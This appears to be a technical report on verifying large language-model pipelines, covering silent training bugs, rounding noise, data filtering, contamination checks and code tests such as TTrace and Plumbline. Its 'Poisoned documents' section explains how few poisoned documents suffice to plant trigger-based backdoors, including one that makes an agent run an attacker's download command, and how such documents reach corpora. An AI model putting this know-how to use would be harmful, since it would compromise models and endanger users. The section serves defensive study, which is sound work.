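# Assurance and verification tools for building and training large AI models

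## What a development pipeline contains and what a check can show

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. A mid-sized model has tens of billions of them. A training program starts with random values and adjusts them over weeks until the model predicts text well. The pipeline is the sequence of data preparation, training, evaluation and release steps that produces the finished model.

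Checking a pipeline is harder than checking most software. An ordinary program that goes wrong tends to crash or give a recognisably wrong answer. Training on faulty code usually continues, the model's error on the training text still falls, and nobody knows in advance what the right weights would have been. A fault that changes the result without a crash or warning is called a silent error. Of the 1,000 fixed bugs that Chen and colleagues (2023) studied in four deep-learning frameworks, 24.3% gave wrong results without a crash. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes the system Amazon uses to check training runs, reports this figure.

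In older branches of engineering, verification means checking that a team built something as specified, and validation means checking that the specification describes what people need. A bridge that matches its drawings exactly passes verification, but it fails validation if the drawings put it in the wrong place. Assurance is justified confidence in a stated claim, together with the evidence and argument behind it.

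Most checks also need a reference, a trusted result to compare with. For most of the computation in training, there is no independently known correct answer, which Tran and Dang (2026) call the oracle problem in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*. People who write checks therefore have to make a reference themselves, for instance by programming the same step twice or by recomputing a small part of it slowly and in higher precision.

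### One model, from data to users

Few developers publish enough for an outsider to follow a model from start to finish. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scored what 41 model releases disclosed about pretraining. None of the 27 that published weights without the full recipe gave access to the training code. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models released with their data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The larger version, with 32 billion weights, took about 56 days to produce on a cluster of 1,024 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at market rates. Olmo 3 is small beside the leading commercial models, but the order of its development stages is still current. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists nearly the same ones.

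A development pipeline starts with data. The Olmo team cleaned 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) from web pages, academic papers, code and other sources, and drew a training mix of about 6 trillion from them. Later stages train the model on conversations, and the software must mark which tokens the model should learn to produce. Wen and colleagues found that the marking for one recent model, GLM-5.3-Flash, left out the token that ends a reply. The loss, the usual measure of prediction error, still fell as expected, even though the model got no training in when to stop.

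Most of the training code comes from outside the team that uses it. Teams combine an open-source framework with libraries that other groups update on their own schedules, and an error can arise wherever these components connect. In one configuration that Wen and colleagues tested, a training step failed to change 92% of the sampled weights that it should have updated, although the loss looked normal.

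Pretraining takes most of the time. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 spent about 9.5 days on 512 processors and another 35 on 1,024, including time lost to crashes. Two shorter runs followed, one on selected material and one on long documents. An error that goes unnoticed during pretraining can waste a lot of computation. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, was 1 trillion tokens into training its SmolLM3 model when the team saw that it was doing worse than expected. The *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) explains that processors holding different slices of the model had all started from the same random seed, when each needed its own. The team had to restart the whole run.

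After pretraining, the model learns from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, then by reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model attempts a task, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Ettinger and colleagues point out that if test questions have slipped into the data of an earlier stage, spurious rewards can raise the model's score as much as true ones. A team could then see the score rise and wrongly conclude that a broken grader works.

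Evaluation runs throughout the pipeline, and the scoring software has faults too. A team that implements a benchmark slightly differently gets a different score and may blame training for the gap. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) describes a simple precaution, which is to run the new scorer on OpenAI's GPT-2 before training anything and compare the result with an established script's on the same 10,042 questions.

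Export converts the weights into the format that serving software uses. Wen and colleagues checked the exports of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and found that two frameworks had left out one of the model's lookup tables. No training record could show this, because export happens after training.

The last stage is serving, which means running the model for users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded the answers of its Claude models for several weeks. In one of them, the model's weights were fine, but a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

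### How a training step changes the weights

Each training step takes a batch of text and asks the model to predict it. The program measures the loss and works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose a little. This slope is the gradient. The optimizer then moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$G_t = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\nabla_\theta L(x_j,\theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,u(G_t)$$

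Here θ stands for the weights, B for the number of examples in the batch, L for the loss on one example, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. The function u is the optimizer's rule. In the simplest case, u returns the gradient unchanged, so a weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.48. The common optimizer AdamW also uses past gradients, as Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* explains.

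One processor cannot hold a large model's weights, gradients and optimizer records. Mehta (2026), in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*, counts 16 bytes per weight for all three together. A model of 70 billion weights therefore needs 1,120 gigabytes, while a typical processor has 80 gigabytes of memory. Engineers can divide the work by giving each processor a share of the examples, a slice of every layer, a group of layers, or some mixture of these. The processors must then combine their partial results.

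Suppose four examples give gradients of 1, 3, 4 and 8 for some weight, so the correct average is 4. One processor handles the first two examples and gets an average of 2, and another handles the rest and gets 6. An operation called all-reduce adds the two averages and returns the sum, 8, to both processors, which halve it to get 4. If the code fails to halve the sum, counts an example twice or drops one, the program still runs, but every later step starts from wrong weights.

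Mehta proves that a training run divided across processors matches a run on a single processor if and only if two conditions hold, assuming deterministic arithmetic, a common starting point and processors that stay synchronized. First, the gradient used for each update must be the true average over the whole batch. Second, processors that share a value must hold identical copies of it. Both conditions have failed in real runs. The first failed in a model that Wen and colleagues examined, which was split across eight processors. The code summed an already complete gradient across them again, so some weights received eight times their correct gradient. The second failed during the training of BLOOM-176B, a large open model from 2022. Copies of the model on different processors gradually diverged with no obvious change in loss or accuracy, and according to Michigan Engineering's *Improving AI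 models*, this left the final models unusable.

### Why two correct runs give different numbers

Mehta proves the match only up to floating-point differences. Computers store floating-point numbers with a fixed number of digits and round off the rest, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions.

Olmo 3 trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three decimal digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even whole numbers. Take 256 and add 1. The exact answer, 257, lies halfway between two available numbers, and the standard rule rounds it to 256. Add another 1 and the same thing happens. Now add the two 1s first:

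(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Both calculations are correct by the rules of the format. Formats with more digits reduce the effect but don't eliminate it. The 92% of weights that did not change had the same cause. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, and the learning rate in that run was 0.000005, so a typical update was lost to rounding.

In a large run, the order of additions, and therefore the rounding, can depend on how the engineers divided the model and on which processor finishes first. Two correct runs can therefore differ in the last digits, and the gap can grow because each step builds on the one before. Tran and Dang measured this gap by training a small medical question-answering model on two software stacks that share no code. Before the first step, the losses agreed to six decimal places. Over the next 42 comparisons, they differed by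 0.134% on average and by 0.316% at most. The difference changed sign 12 times, as expected from rounding, whereas a systematic mistake would tend to keep the same sign.

Rounding or run-to-run variation can make numbers differ even when there is no fault. The size of that difference is called the noise floor, and a checker that compares numbers needs a tolerance above it. If the tolerance is too tight, the checker raises false alarms on correct runs, and if it is too loose, the checker misses real faults.

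A tolerance is sometimes easy to choose. Wen and colleagues found that one optimizer lost its step count whenever a run stopped and resumed. The loss then strayed by up to 3.7% from that of an uninterrupted run, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed from one another by at most 0.02%. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case. During a ByteDance run on about a thousand processors, an alert went off after more than 3,000 steps, and experts experimented for five days without finding the cause, a timing error that corrupted a few rows of one table when rare combinations of tokens appeared. At the first step where the faulty run departed from a correct one, the loss differed by 0.00001, on a value of around 4.5. As a proportion of the loss, that is roughly a hundredth of the largest difference Wen and colleagues saw between uninterrupted runs. The two cases involve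 different models, so the comparison is loose, but a tolerance at the usual noise level would have missed the error at that step. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues instead removed the noise by making runs reproducible bit for bit.

### Where the practice comes from

Two papers from Google described the problem before large language models existed. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues pointed out that the learning code may be 5% or less of a mature system, with the rest moving data in and out. They warned that no input is ever really independent, so "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and that settings files, which can grow larger than the code, often go untested. In *The ML Test Score* (2017), Breck, Cai and colleagues turned such warnings into 28 tests of data, models, infrastructure and monitoring. A system's score was its lowest total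 among the four groups, so a high total in one could not make up for a low total in another. Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams at Google and found that no test was used by more than 80% of them. Perhaps the most important test, which compares the inputs a model receives in training with those it receives in service, was among the least used.

Both papers were written for much smaller systems, such as models that predict clicks on advertisements. Those models retrain continually, and the right answer, whether the user clicked, is often known within minutes. Much of the advice still applies. Breck and colleagues recommended training for a single step as a test that takes little compute, and Wen and colleagues still do so, with a far stricter comparison. The mismatch between training and service now appears when one program formats conversations differently from another.

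Other parts of Breck and colleagues' guidance no longer fit. They wanted training to be reproducible, ideally so that two runs on the same data give identical models, but a second full run of Olmo 3 would take another 56 days. Teams now often start from weights and code that others made, and of the 61 problems that Wen and colleagues found in September and October 2026, 27 were in software that the training framework depends on. Reinforcement learning has added graders, which can introduce errors of their own. At Amazon, a coding agent now helps by choosing and running the checks, while a person approves its plans and confirms its findings.

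### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A developer may claim that the code followed the specification, that the model behaves well on tests, or that the model is safe. People often wrongly treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

A training run that looks healthy is weak evidence that its code is right. When one framework loaded gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, it swapped the rows and columns of a matrix in each of the model's 32 expert blocks. The matrices are square, so checking their dimensions could not reveal the error. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of the 1.48 that a correct load gives, but the loss then fell and the run passed its test for stable training. Wen and colleagues found 32 silent problems, at least 16 of them in runs that passed this test.

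Good scores can mislead in the same way. Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A fault that doesn't affect scores sometimes hardly matters, but users noticed this one, and Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Correct training code is little evidence that the trained model will behave well. Tran and Dang showed that two independent programs trained nearly the same medical model, but they explicitly did not claim that it answers medical questions correctly. Two programs can produce nearly the same model even if that model gives bad advice. The gap between correct code and good behaviour can be wider in reinforcement learning, because a faultless implementation will train the model to do the wrong thing if the grader rewards it.

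A claim that a model is safe covers how people will use it, including in situations nobody tested and by people who want to do harm. Test results are evidence about safety only when combined with an argument that the tests resemble that use, and published results often omit information this argument needs. None of the 41 releases in *What Carries Forward?* met its criterion for reporting how much the training data overlapped with the tests, so readers cannot tell how much of a score comes from memorization. Verification supports one step of the argument, which is that the tested model is the one its developers meant to train and the one users will get.

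## Checking the training data

Four of the six open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a release from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, trained on 22 trillion tokens each. No team can read that much, so teams use programs to run simple tests on every document and people to judge a few thousand of them.

### Structure and distribution

A team usually begins by comparing each record with a schema, a written description of the fields a record must have and the type of each. This check takes one pass over the data and little compute compared with training, and it lists the records that break a rule. A distribution check then compares summary statistics, such as average document length or the share of each language, with those of an earlier batch or with what the team expected. This check only flags unusual numbers, so someone has to work out what they mean.

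In the late 2010s, Google's TensorFlow Data Validation and Amazon's Deequ automated checks on tables of customer or click records. An engineer could declare that an age column must never be empty or negative, and the tool would flag any batch that broke the rule. Web text has little structure to check in this way, and a page of spam with a valid address, date and body would pass.

The *K2-Horizon* team converts its web data into typed columns, which makes it easy to count and select documents by topic, quality and length. But it also ranks reading documents among its most valuable practices, and wrote a small tool that displays them at random. When the team looked at the maths problems with the longest solutions, it found mostly requests to test or factor large numbers, not the hardest problems it had expected. These requests made up 4% of the problems but 59% of one model's solutions that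 exceeded the length limit.

Other models wrote about 10 trillion of the training tokens, and such synthetic text tends to be repetitive. One model ended 73% of the programming tasks it produced by wishing the reader good luck. To catch subtler repetition, the team compressed large samples, since repetitive text shrinks more. Text from an early version of one pipeline shrank noticeably more than natural text, while text from the final version shrank by nearly the same amount as natural text.

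### Duplicates

Web crawls save the same pages repeatedly. Ettinger and colleagues first applied quick checks of length, symbols and language, which cut the web collection for Olmo 3 from 252.6 billion documents to about 38.8 billion. They then computed a hash of each document, a short code that is the same for identical texts. Keeping one document per hash left 12.8 billion.

Near-copies, such as a news story under two different page headers, have different hashes. Comparing every pair of 12.8 billion documents would take about 80 billion billion comparisons, so the team used a shortcut called MinHash. Let A and B be the sets of short word sequences in two documents. Their similarity is the share of sequences that occur in both:

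$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A program assigns every sequence a random-looking number and keeps only the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals J, the share of their distinct sequences that occur in both. If 80 of 100 distinct sequences occur in both documents, the smallest numbers match 80% of the time. The program repeats this with many different numberings and compares in full only the documents that match often. This pass left 9.8 billion documents. A final pass removed about 14% of the text by deleting repeated passages of 500 bytes or more from inside documents, while keeping at least one copy of each.

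Missed duplicates waste computation and encourage the model to memorise. If a copy of the held-out text stays in the training data, the loss on that text will also be misleadingly low. Removing duplicates can distort the data, so the distribution checks are worth repeating afterwards. In one K2-Horizon collection, prompts with a single formatting rule fell from about half of the examples to 22% because they had few distinct versions. Ettinger and colleagues later deliberately reintroduced some repetition, using the best documents up to seven times.

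### Unwanted material

Some filters apply fixed rules to a document, while others use a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter that combines the two to find text related to biological threats. Its classifier examines only documents that contain at least two keywords from a list, and used about 0.83% as much computation as training the main model. This approach saves computation, but harmful documents with fewer than two of the keywords never reach the classifier.

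Filtering personal data requires more context, because an employer's name is acceptable in a research article but not in a bank statement. Ettinger and colleagues therefore had one model look for personal details in academic PDFs and another identify the type of document. Their rules removed 4.9% of the files. They ran the first model on only the opening page to save computation, so it would probably have missed a passport number on page ten.

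If a filter misses too much of the material it should remove, developers may not notice until the finished model answers questions it should not be able to answer. Removing too much weakens the model in related subjects, such as ordinary biology. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that information with both good and harmful uses is hard to filter well, but describes filtering as safer than relying on later training to suppress what the model has learned.

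Teams also disagree about whether to remove wrong answers. The K2-Horizon team did not check most of its synthetic maths solutions or run its synthetic code. It reasoned that a solution with a wrong ending still contains thousands of useful tokens, so it removed only defects that spoil many tokens at once, such as endless loops. This argument works best for scattered mistakes, because if the model that wrote the solutions makes the same mistake every time, more data will reinforce it.

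### Measuring a filter

To measure a filter, a team draws a sample of documents, has people label each one, and compares the labels with what the filter did. The miss rate, m, is the share of harmful documents that the filter keeps. The false removal rate, f, is the share of harmless documents that it removes. With N documents in the corpus, of which a proportion p are harmful:

$$\text{harmful kept} = N\,p\,m, \qquad \text{harmless removed} = N\,(1-p)\,f$$

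If one in 10,000 documents is harmful, a corpus of 10 billion documents, about the size of Olmo 3's web collection after duplicate removal, contains a million harmful ones. A filter that misses only 1% of these still leaves 10,000 in the training data. If it also removes 0.1% of harmless documents, it discards about 10 million of them, and only 9% of what it removes is harmful.

In practice, the team knows neither p nor m at the start. A random sample of 10,000 documents would contain about one harmful document, far too few to estimate a miss rate. Instead, the team can collect 1,000 harmful documents from specialist sources and run the filter on them. If the filter keeps 10, the estimated miss rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. To find p, people label a sample of what the filter removed from the corpus. If 9% of the 11 million removed documents are harmful,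 the filter caught about 990,000, and dividing by 0.99 gives about a million harmful documents in the original corpus. Roughly 5,000 to 18,000 of them therefore remain after filtering. This estimate assumes that the collected documents resemble the harmful ones in the corpus, which may be false because documents that are easy to collect are often easy to recognise.

Reading a sample of the kept documents can miss a large number of harmful ones. When a random sample of n documents contains no harmful ones, the 95% upper limit on their share is about 3/n. A sample of 3,000 with no harmful documents is therefore consistent with a share of up to 0.1%, or 10 million documents in this corpus.

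### Test questions

Teams usually find test questions that a model could have memorised by looking for word sequences that occur in both the tests and the training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search tool for very large text collections, cuts each test item into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and calculates the share that occurs in the corpus. An item counts as clean if this share is below 20% and dirty if it is 80% or more.

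Other teams choose different lengths, so their contamination figures are hard to compare. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open training corpus, uses sequences of 13 words after removing common ones such as "the". The K2-Horizon team uses eight tokens, extends each match as far as it goes, and gives rare wording more weight. It removed 88,625 documents containing 197,149 matches, and 84.6% of the matches were with MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two related tests of general knowledge. The team scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 whose results it reports, so anyone who tests these models on another benchmark has to check the overlap again.

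Checking requires a search through the whole corpus, though some teams limit it. Ettinger and colleagues concentrated on the later training stages, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most near the end of training. When a check misses test material, the only symptom is a score that is too high. The first version of Ettinger and colleagues' tool missed a reading test called SQuAD v2 because of an error in preparing the text. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the script that built the dataset left one source out of the check, which everyone assumed was used only for testing. It turned out that 175 of 450 logic questions shared a 13-word sequence with the training data, and removing them changed models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 percentage points.

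Canary strings are an easier precaution. Benchmark writers put a long random code in each of the benchmark's files, and before training, developers drop any document that contains the code. If a finished model can complete the code from its first few characters, a file containing it was probably in the training data. The method fails when someone copies a question to a web page without the code.

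Both methods miss paraphrases. Suppose a test includes the question "Tom has 3 apples and buys 2 more. How many does he have?" A website might contain the question "If Tom adds 2 apples to the 3 in his bag, what is the total?" The two versions share no long sequence of words, and the website has no canary string, but a model that has learned one version has an advantage on the other. *Excess Separability* (2026) and *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) both cite experiments in which word matching missed rephrased questions, and *Excess Separability* adds that these questions still inflated scores.

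One response is to compare the meanings of texts. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a search that converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. This takes more computation and can wrongly flag texts as matches, such as two arithmetic problems that differ only in their numbers.

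Another response is to test the finished model on rephrased questions. If it answers 80% of the original questions correctly but only 65% of equally difficult new versions, it has probably memorised some of the original wording. This test doesn't require access to the training data, but somebody has to write the new questions and make sure they are no harder. A model trained on many paraphrases of the original questions may also do well on both sets.

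*Excess Separability* also describes a test based on the order of a benchmark's questions. If a model was not trained on the benchmark file, only chance would make it assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one. For such a model, the chance that the published order is more probable than all of 99 random shuffles is 1 in 100. The test misses contamination from paraphrases or from questions that entered the training data one at a time.

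Developers can measure how well these filters work by planting test questions in ordinary data. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), the team planted 3,092 questions, some copied exactly and others altered, and the filter missed 12. That miss rate is very low, but the team had tuned the filter on planted questions of this kind, so it could be higher for other kinds of rewording.

### Sources and licences

A record of sources and licences lets a team check each document's origin against the terms on which it may use the text. Keeping the record takes little work if the team starts early, but reconstructing it later may be impossible. Mistakes in the record don't affect the loss or the test scores, so the team finds out about them when a publisher complains or when it has to remove a source and cannot find all of it.

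Licence terms can change what goes into a model. Ettinger and colleagues found a useful maths collection, but Meta's Llama models had generated it, and the Llama licence added restrictions. The team used a different model to generate 5.6 billion tokens of replacement text, which worked slightly better than the original in a small trial. To collect academic papers, they used a crawler that identified itself, followed websites' instructions to crawlers and did not bypass paywalls. The *MixtureVitae* team went further and built its corpus mainly from sources with permissive licences.

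Such a record may list a licence for a collection whose compiler did not have the rights to every page in it. Outsiders also have to take the record on trust unless the developer can prove which data it used. Knowing where a document came from also matters for security, because some sources let strangers add text.

### Poisoned documents

Data poisoning means adding documents to a corpus to change how a model behaves. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports a test of this assumption by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They tried to make models produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase.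 Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. With three runs per setting and some variation in the amount of clean data, they trained 72 models in total. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

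Gibberish output does little damage, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic also cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Studies from 2026 answer some of these questions.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of up to 4 billion weights to carry out tasks on a computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data, using documents such as a routine software note saying that a certain kind of file path calls for a certain command. The command downloads and runs an attacker's program. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts containing such a path, even after later training on clean data, and it scored normally on ordinary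 tests. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rarer trigger, the figure was 1.4% in a single run. A harmful behaviour can therefore survive clean training, but this study does not show that a few hundred documents would plant it reliably.

An attacker must also get the documents into the corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated posting comments on web pages and followed them through a standard data pipeline. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of pages, text extraction preserved 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters. Together, these rates mean that about 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which software that posts comments automatically could do.

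Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to poison, but Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the effect after later training. Graf and colleagues planted a general preference for one company over another. Ordinary training on conversations might weaken such a preference more easily than a rule that applies only when a trigger appears, but neither study tested this explanation.

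This makes random sampling nearly useless against a deliberate attack, although it is good at finding common faults, such as the glut of prime-number problems. The 13-billion-weight model in the 2025 study trained on 260 billion tokens. If documents average 1,000 tokens, that is 260 million documents, of which about one in a million is poisoned. A random sample of 10,000 documents has a 1% chance of including a poisoned one. For a 95% chance, people would have to read about 3.1 million. If the corpus doubles while the number of poisoned documents stays constant, the sample has to double too.

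Scanning every document avoids the sampling problem, but a filter can still miss poisoned documents. If 25,000 of them reach a filter that catches 99%, 250 get through. Existing detectors often perform much worse than that. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), most of the tested configurations found none of 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 harmless ones.

Some poisoned data may have no recognisable content. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, while it wrote short answers to everyday requests. They then deleted every answer that seemed to mention or praise the target. Other models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. None of 11 defences applied to the data reliably stopped this, even one that filtered the data using exact knowledge of how the attack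 worked. But the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, and the main experiments poisoned the whole fine-tuning dataset. The attack therefore mainly threatens teams that take a dataset from a source they don't control.

Anthropic argues that defenders still have an advantage, because the attacker must choose the documents first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. To use this advantage, a team has to limit which sources can contribute text, search the whole corpus for known patterns, and test the model. Hu and colleagues also recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, since a dangerous command is easier to recognise than the training document that led the model to produce it.

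## Checking the training code before a long run

Faulty training code can still lower the loss, because a step only has to point roughly downhill. Let g be the true gradient and v the direction that the code actually computes. For a small learning rate η, one step changes the loss by about

$$L(\theta-\eta v)-L(\theta)\approx-\eta\,(g\cdot v)$$

The loss therefore falls whenever g·v is positive. For example, if a model has two weights and a gradient of (3, 4), correct code moves along (3, 4), and the loss falls by 25η. If a bug skips the first weight, the code moves along (0, 4), and the loss still falls by 16η. The loss curve is less steep than it should be, but a developer who has never seen the correct curve cannot tell.

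Other faults distort both the training and the measurement used to check it. GLM-5.3-Flash's training omitted the end-of-reply token, and so did the loss calculation, so the loss did not reflect the model's failure to learn that token.

Finding a fault late can take up a lot of engineers' time. Wen and colleagues cite a production platform where engineers took an average of 34.7 hours to diagnose an escalated training failure. Three kinds of check can find faults before a long run starts: sanity checks on the model alone, differential testing (running two implementations on the same input and comparing their results), and formal proof that the distributed version computes the same thing as the original.

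### Sanity checks on a single batch

The quickest checks test properties that almost any sound model should have, so they need no reference to compare against. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) describes a library that runs 18 of them on one batch of data, typically in about a second. One checks that the optimizer includes every weight it should train. If a developer replaces a model's last layer after creating the optimizer, for example, the new layer never learns. Another checks the starting loss. An untrained classifier with 10 classes should give each class a probability of about 10%, for a loss of about ln 10, or 2.3. A much higher loss suggests badly chosen initial weights.

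The library tests whether the examples in a batch influence one another by replacing one example with a copy of its neighbour and checking that the outputs for all the other examples stay the same. This test found a bug in GCViT, an image model in the widely used timm collection, that was not visible in the loss and accuracy curves. The model cuts each image into windows and gives every window some information about the whole image. With two images of two windows each, the windows come in the order A, A, B, B, but the code supplied the information in the order A, B, A, B. Half the windows therefore received information about the wrong image, and the model's prediction for an image depended on which other images were in the batch.

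Gwardys froze the library and then inserted 17 kinds of bug into 191 models from families not used to develop it. The library detected 78% of the bugs. Training on a single batch to see whether the loss drops, a commonly recommended check, detected 22%. The library also reported a failure on 11 of the 191 unmodified models, though some alarms of this kind are caused by deliberate design choices.

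The 78% probably overstates what a team would see in practice, because Gwardys both chose the bugs and wrote the checks. He therefore went through two collections of real bugs. Only 3 of the 28 from Stack Overflow, a programming help site, were silent bugs that a test of one model on one batch could catch, though the 28 also included crashes and misunderstandings. Such a test could also catch 3 of the 18 silent errors that other researchers had gathered to test TrainCheck, a tool that monitors running jobs. Most of those errors came from distributed training, compilers or frameworks, which a small test on one processor hardly exercises.

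### Comparing one step with a simpler program

*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) checks a distributed training program by comparing it with a version that runs on one processor, which is simpler and easier to trust because it needs no code for dividing work and combining results. The tool, later renamed nnTrace, starts both programs with identical weights, gives them the same data and runs a single training step. It records the tensors (arrays of numbers) that enter and leave each part of the model, joins the slices held by different processors, and compares the two programs' tensors. If copies that should be identical differ between processors, the tool detects the conflict while joining the slices.

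The comparison needs a tolerance for rounding error, which developers often set at a few percent based on experience. Jiang and colleagues instead run the reference twice, changing the inputs the second time by about as much as rounding would. The gap between the two runs at each layer gives an estimate of the difference that rounding alone could cause. They also prove that the expected error in the model's outputs grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, as long as no layer greatly magnifies small disturbances. In experiments with up to 128 layers, a correct distributed program stayed close to the estimate, with errors about the size of a single rounding error, while two real bugs produced errors about 100 times that size.

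One of these bugs was in code that divided the table for converting tokens into vectors across several processors. The code picked the wrong entries for some tokens. TTrace's comparison found the bug in 54 seconds, while the training loss took more than 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ from the reference by 3%.

An error in the token table spreads into every layer after it, so finding the faulty part takes another step. The tool overwrites each part's inputs with the same made-up values in both programs, so only the faulty part's output differs.

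Jiang and colleagues collected 11 known silent bugs in Megatron-LM, a framework from the chip maker NVIDIA, and a related library, and their tool detected all of them. It also found three new bugs in the latest releases, which NVIDIA confirmed. But their reference has to fit on one processor, so they tested small models and would miss a fault that appears only at full size. A team could move part of the reference's work to ordinary computer memory, but the test would be slower and the extra code might itself be wrong.

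A more basic weakness is that both programs usually share the code that defines the model. If that code computes a layer incorrectly, both programs produce the same error and the comparison passes. Wen and colleagues raise this objection about newly released models, whose code few people have used. They also cite an experiment in which comparing runs of largely the same software on two types of processor missed 30 of 31 silent bugs that another method had found.

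### Plumbline step by step

Plumbline, which Amazon described in November 2026, avoids this problem by taking its references from outside the code under test. These include the files of the official model release, results derived directly from a formula, and separate recalculations in higher precision. Each version of Plumbline also has fixed pass and fail rules, so the agent running the checks cannot loosen them.

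Many parts of a training run have exactly one correct output, and Plumbline requires an exact match for these. It first compares the installed software versions with those the framework declares. It then runs every conversation in its sample datasets through the framework's data code and compares the tokens, and the marks showing which ones to learn, with those from the official template. Before loading a model, it fills every weight with an invalid value, so that any weight the loader skips stays visibly invalid. When a run stops and resumes, the state on every processor must match the saved state bit for bit. To check export, Plumbline trains for one step at a learning rate of zero, which should leave the weights unchanged, and requires the exported weights to equal the original ones.

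Teams often use a much looser rule than an exact match. Under NVIDIA's guidelines for adding a model to one of its libraries, for instance, a resumed run should stay within 1% of an uninterrupted one. For the model whose optimizer lost its step count, a fault with 49 times the effect of normal run-to-run variation would still pass.

Gradients cannot match exactly, because two correct programs round differently. For these, Plumbline takes the first few layers of the released model, enough to include every type of layer, and trains them for one step. It compares the gradients with those of the model's own published code, which runs in 32-bit precision on an ordinary processor and handles each document separately. It then repeats the test with one setting changed at a time, because a layer that works under the standard settings can fail under others. For each component, such as attention, it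 computes the relative error

$$s=\frac{\lVert g-g_{\text{ref}}\rVert_2}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert_2}$$

where g is the gradient from the framework, g_ref is the reference gradient, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The component fails if

$$s>4\max(F_1,F_2)$$

F₁ and F₂ are noise floors, measured in the same way as s. F₁ is the difference between two runs of the unchanged recipe, and F₂ is the difference between 16-bit and 32-bit runs of the reference. If F₁ were 0.3% and F₂ were 0.5%, the limit would be 2%. The bug that multiplied some gradients by eight gives s = 7 (700%) for the affected weights, far above any plausible limit. Small faults are harder to catch. Faults that affect only a few weights in a large component are also harder to catch, because the correct gradients around them dilute the error.

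The limit of four leaves little margin. Wen and colleagues examined these tests for three models on three frameworks. In runs with no known defect, the error reached up to 3.44 times the larger noise floor. In runs that failed because of a known defect, the lowest error was 4.35 times that floor. A slightly noisier model could therefore trigger a false alarm. The second figure also covers only defects that failed the test, so a defect that raised the error to three times the floor would have passed and not been counted.

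Finally, Plumbline runs the full model, first on a small dataset and then for 100 steps on each of three kinds of text. These convergence checks ask only whether the run followed its recipe and stayed stable. In September and October 2026, Amazon applied the whole procedure to five models on up to three frameworks and found 61 problems:

| Part of the procedure | Problems it found first | Silent ones among them |
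|---|---|---|
| Checks of data, loading, saving, optimizer and export | 26 | 23 |
| One-step gradient comparison | 10 | 6 |
| Reading the code while preparing the tests | 4 | 2 |
| Convergence checks | 21 | 1 |
| Total | 61 | 32 |

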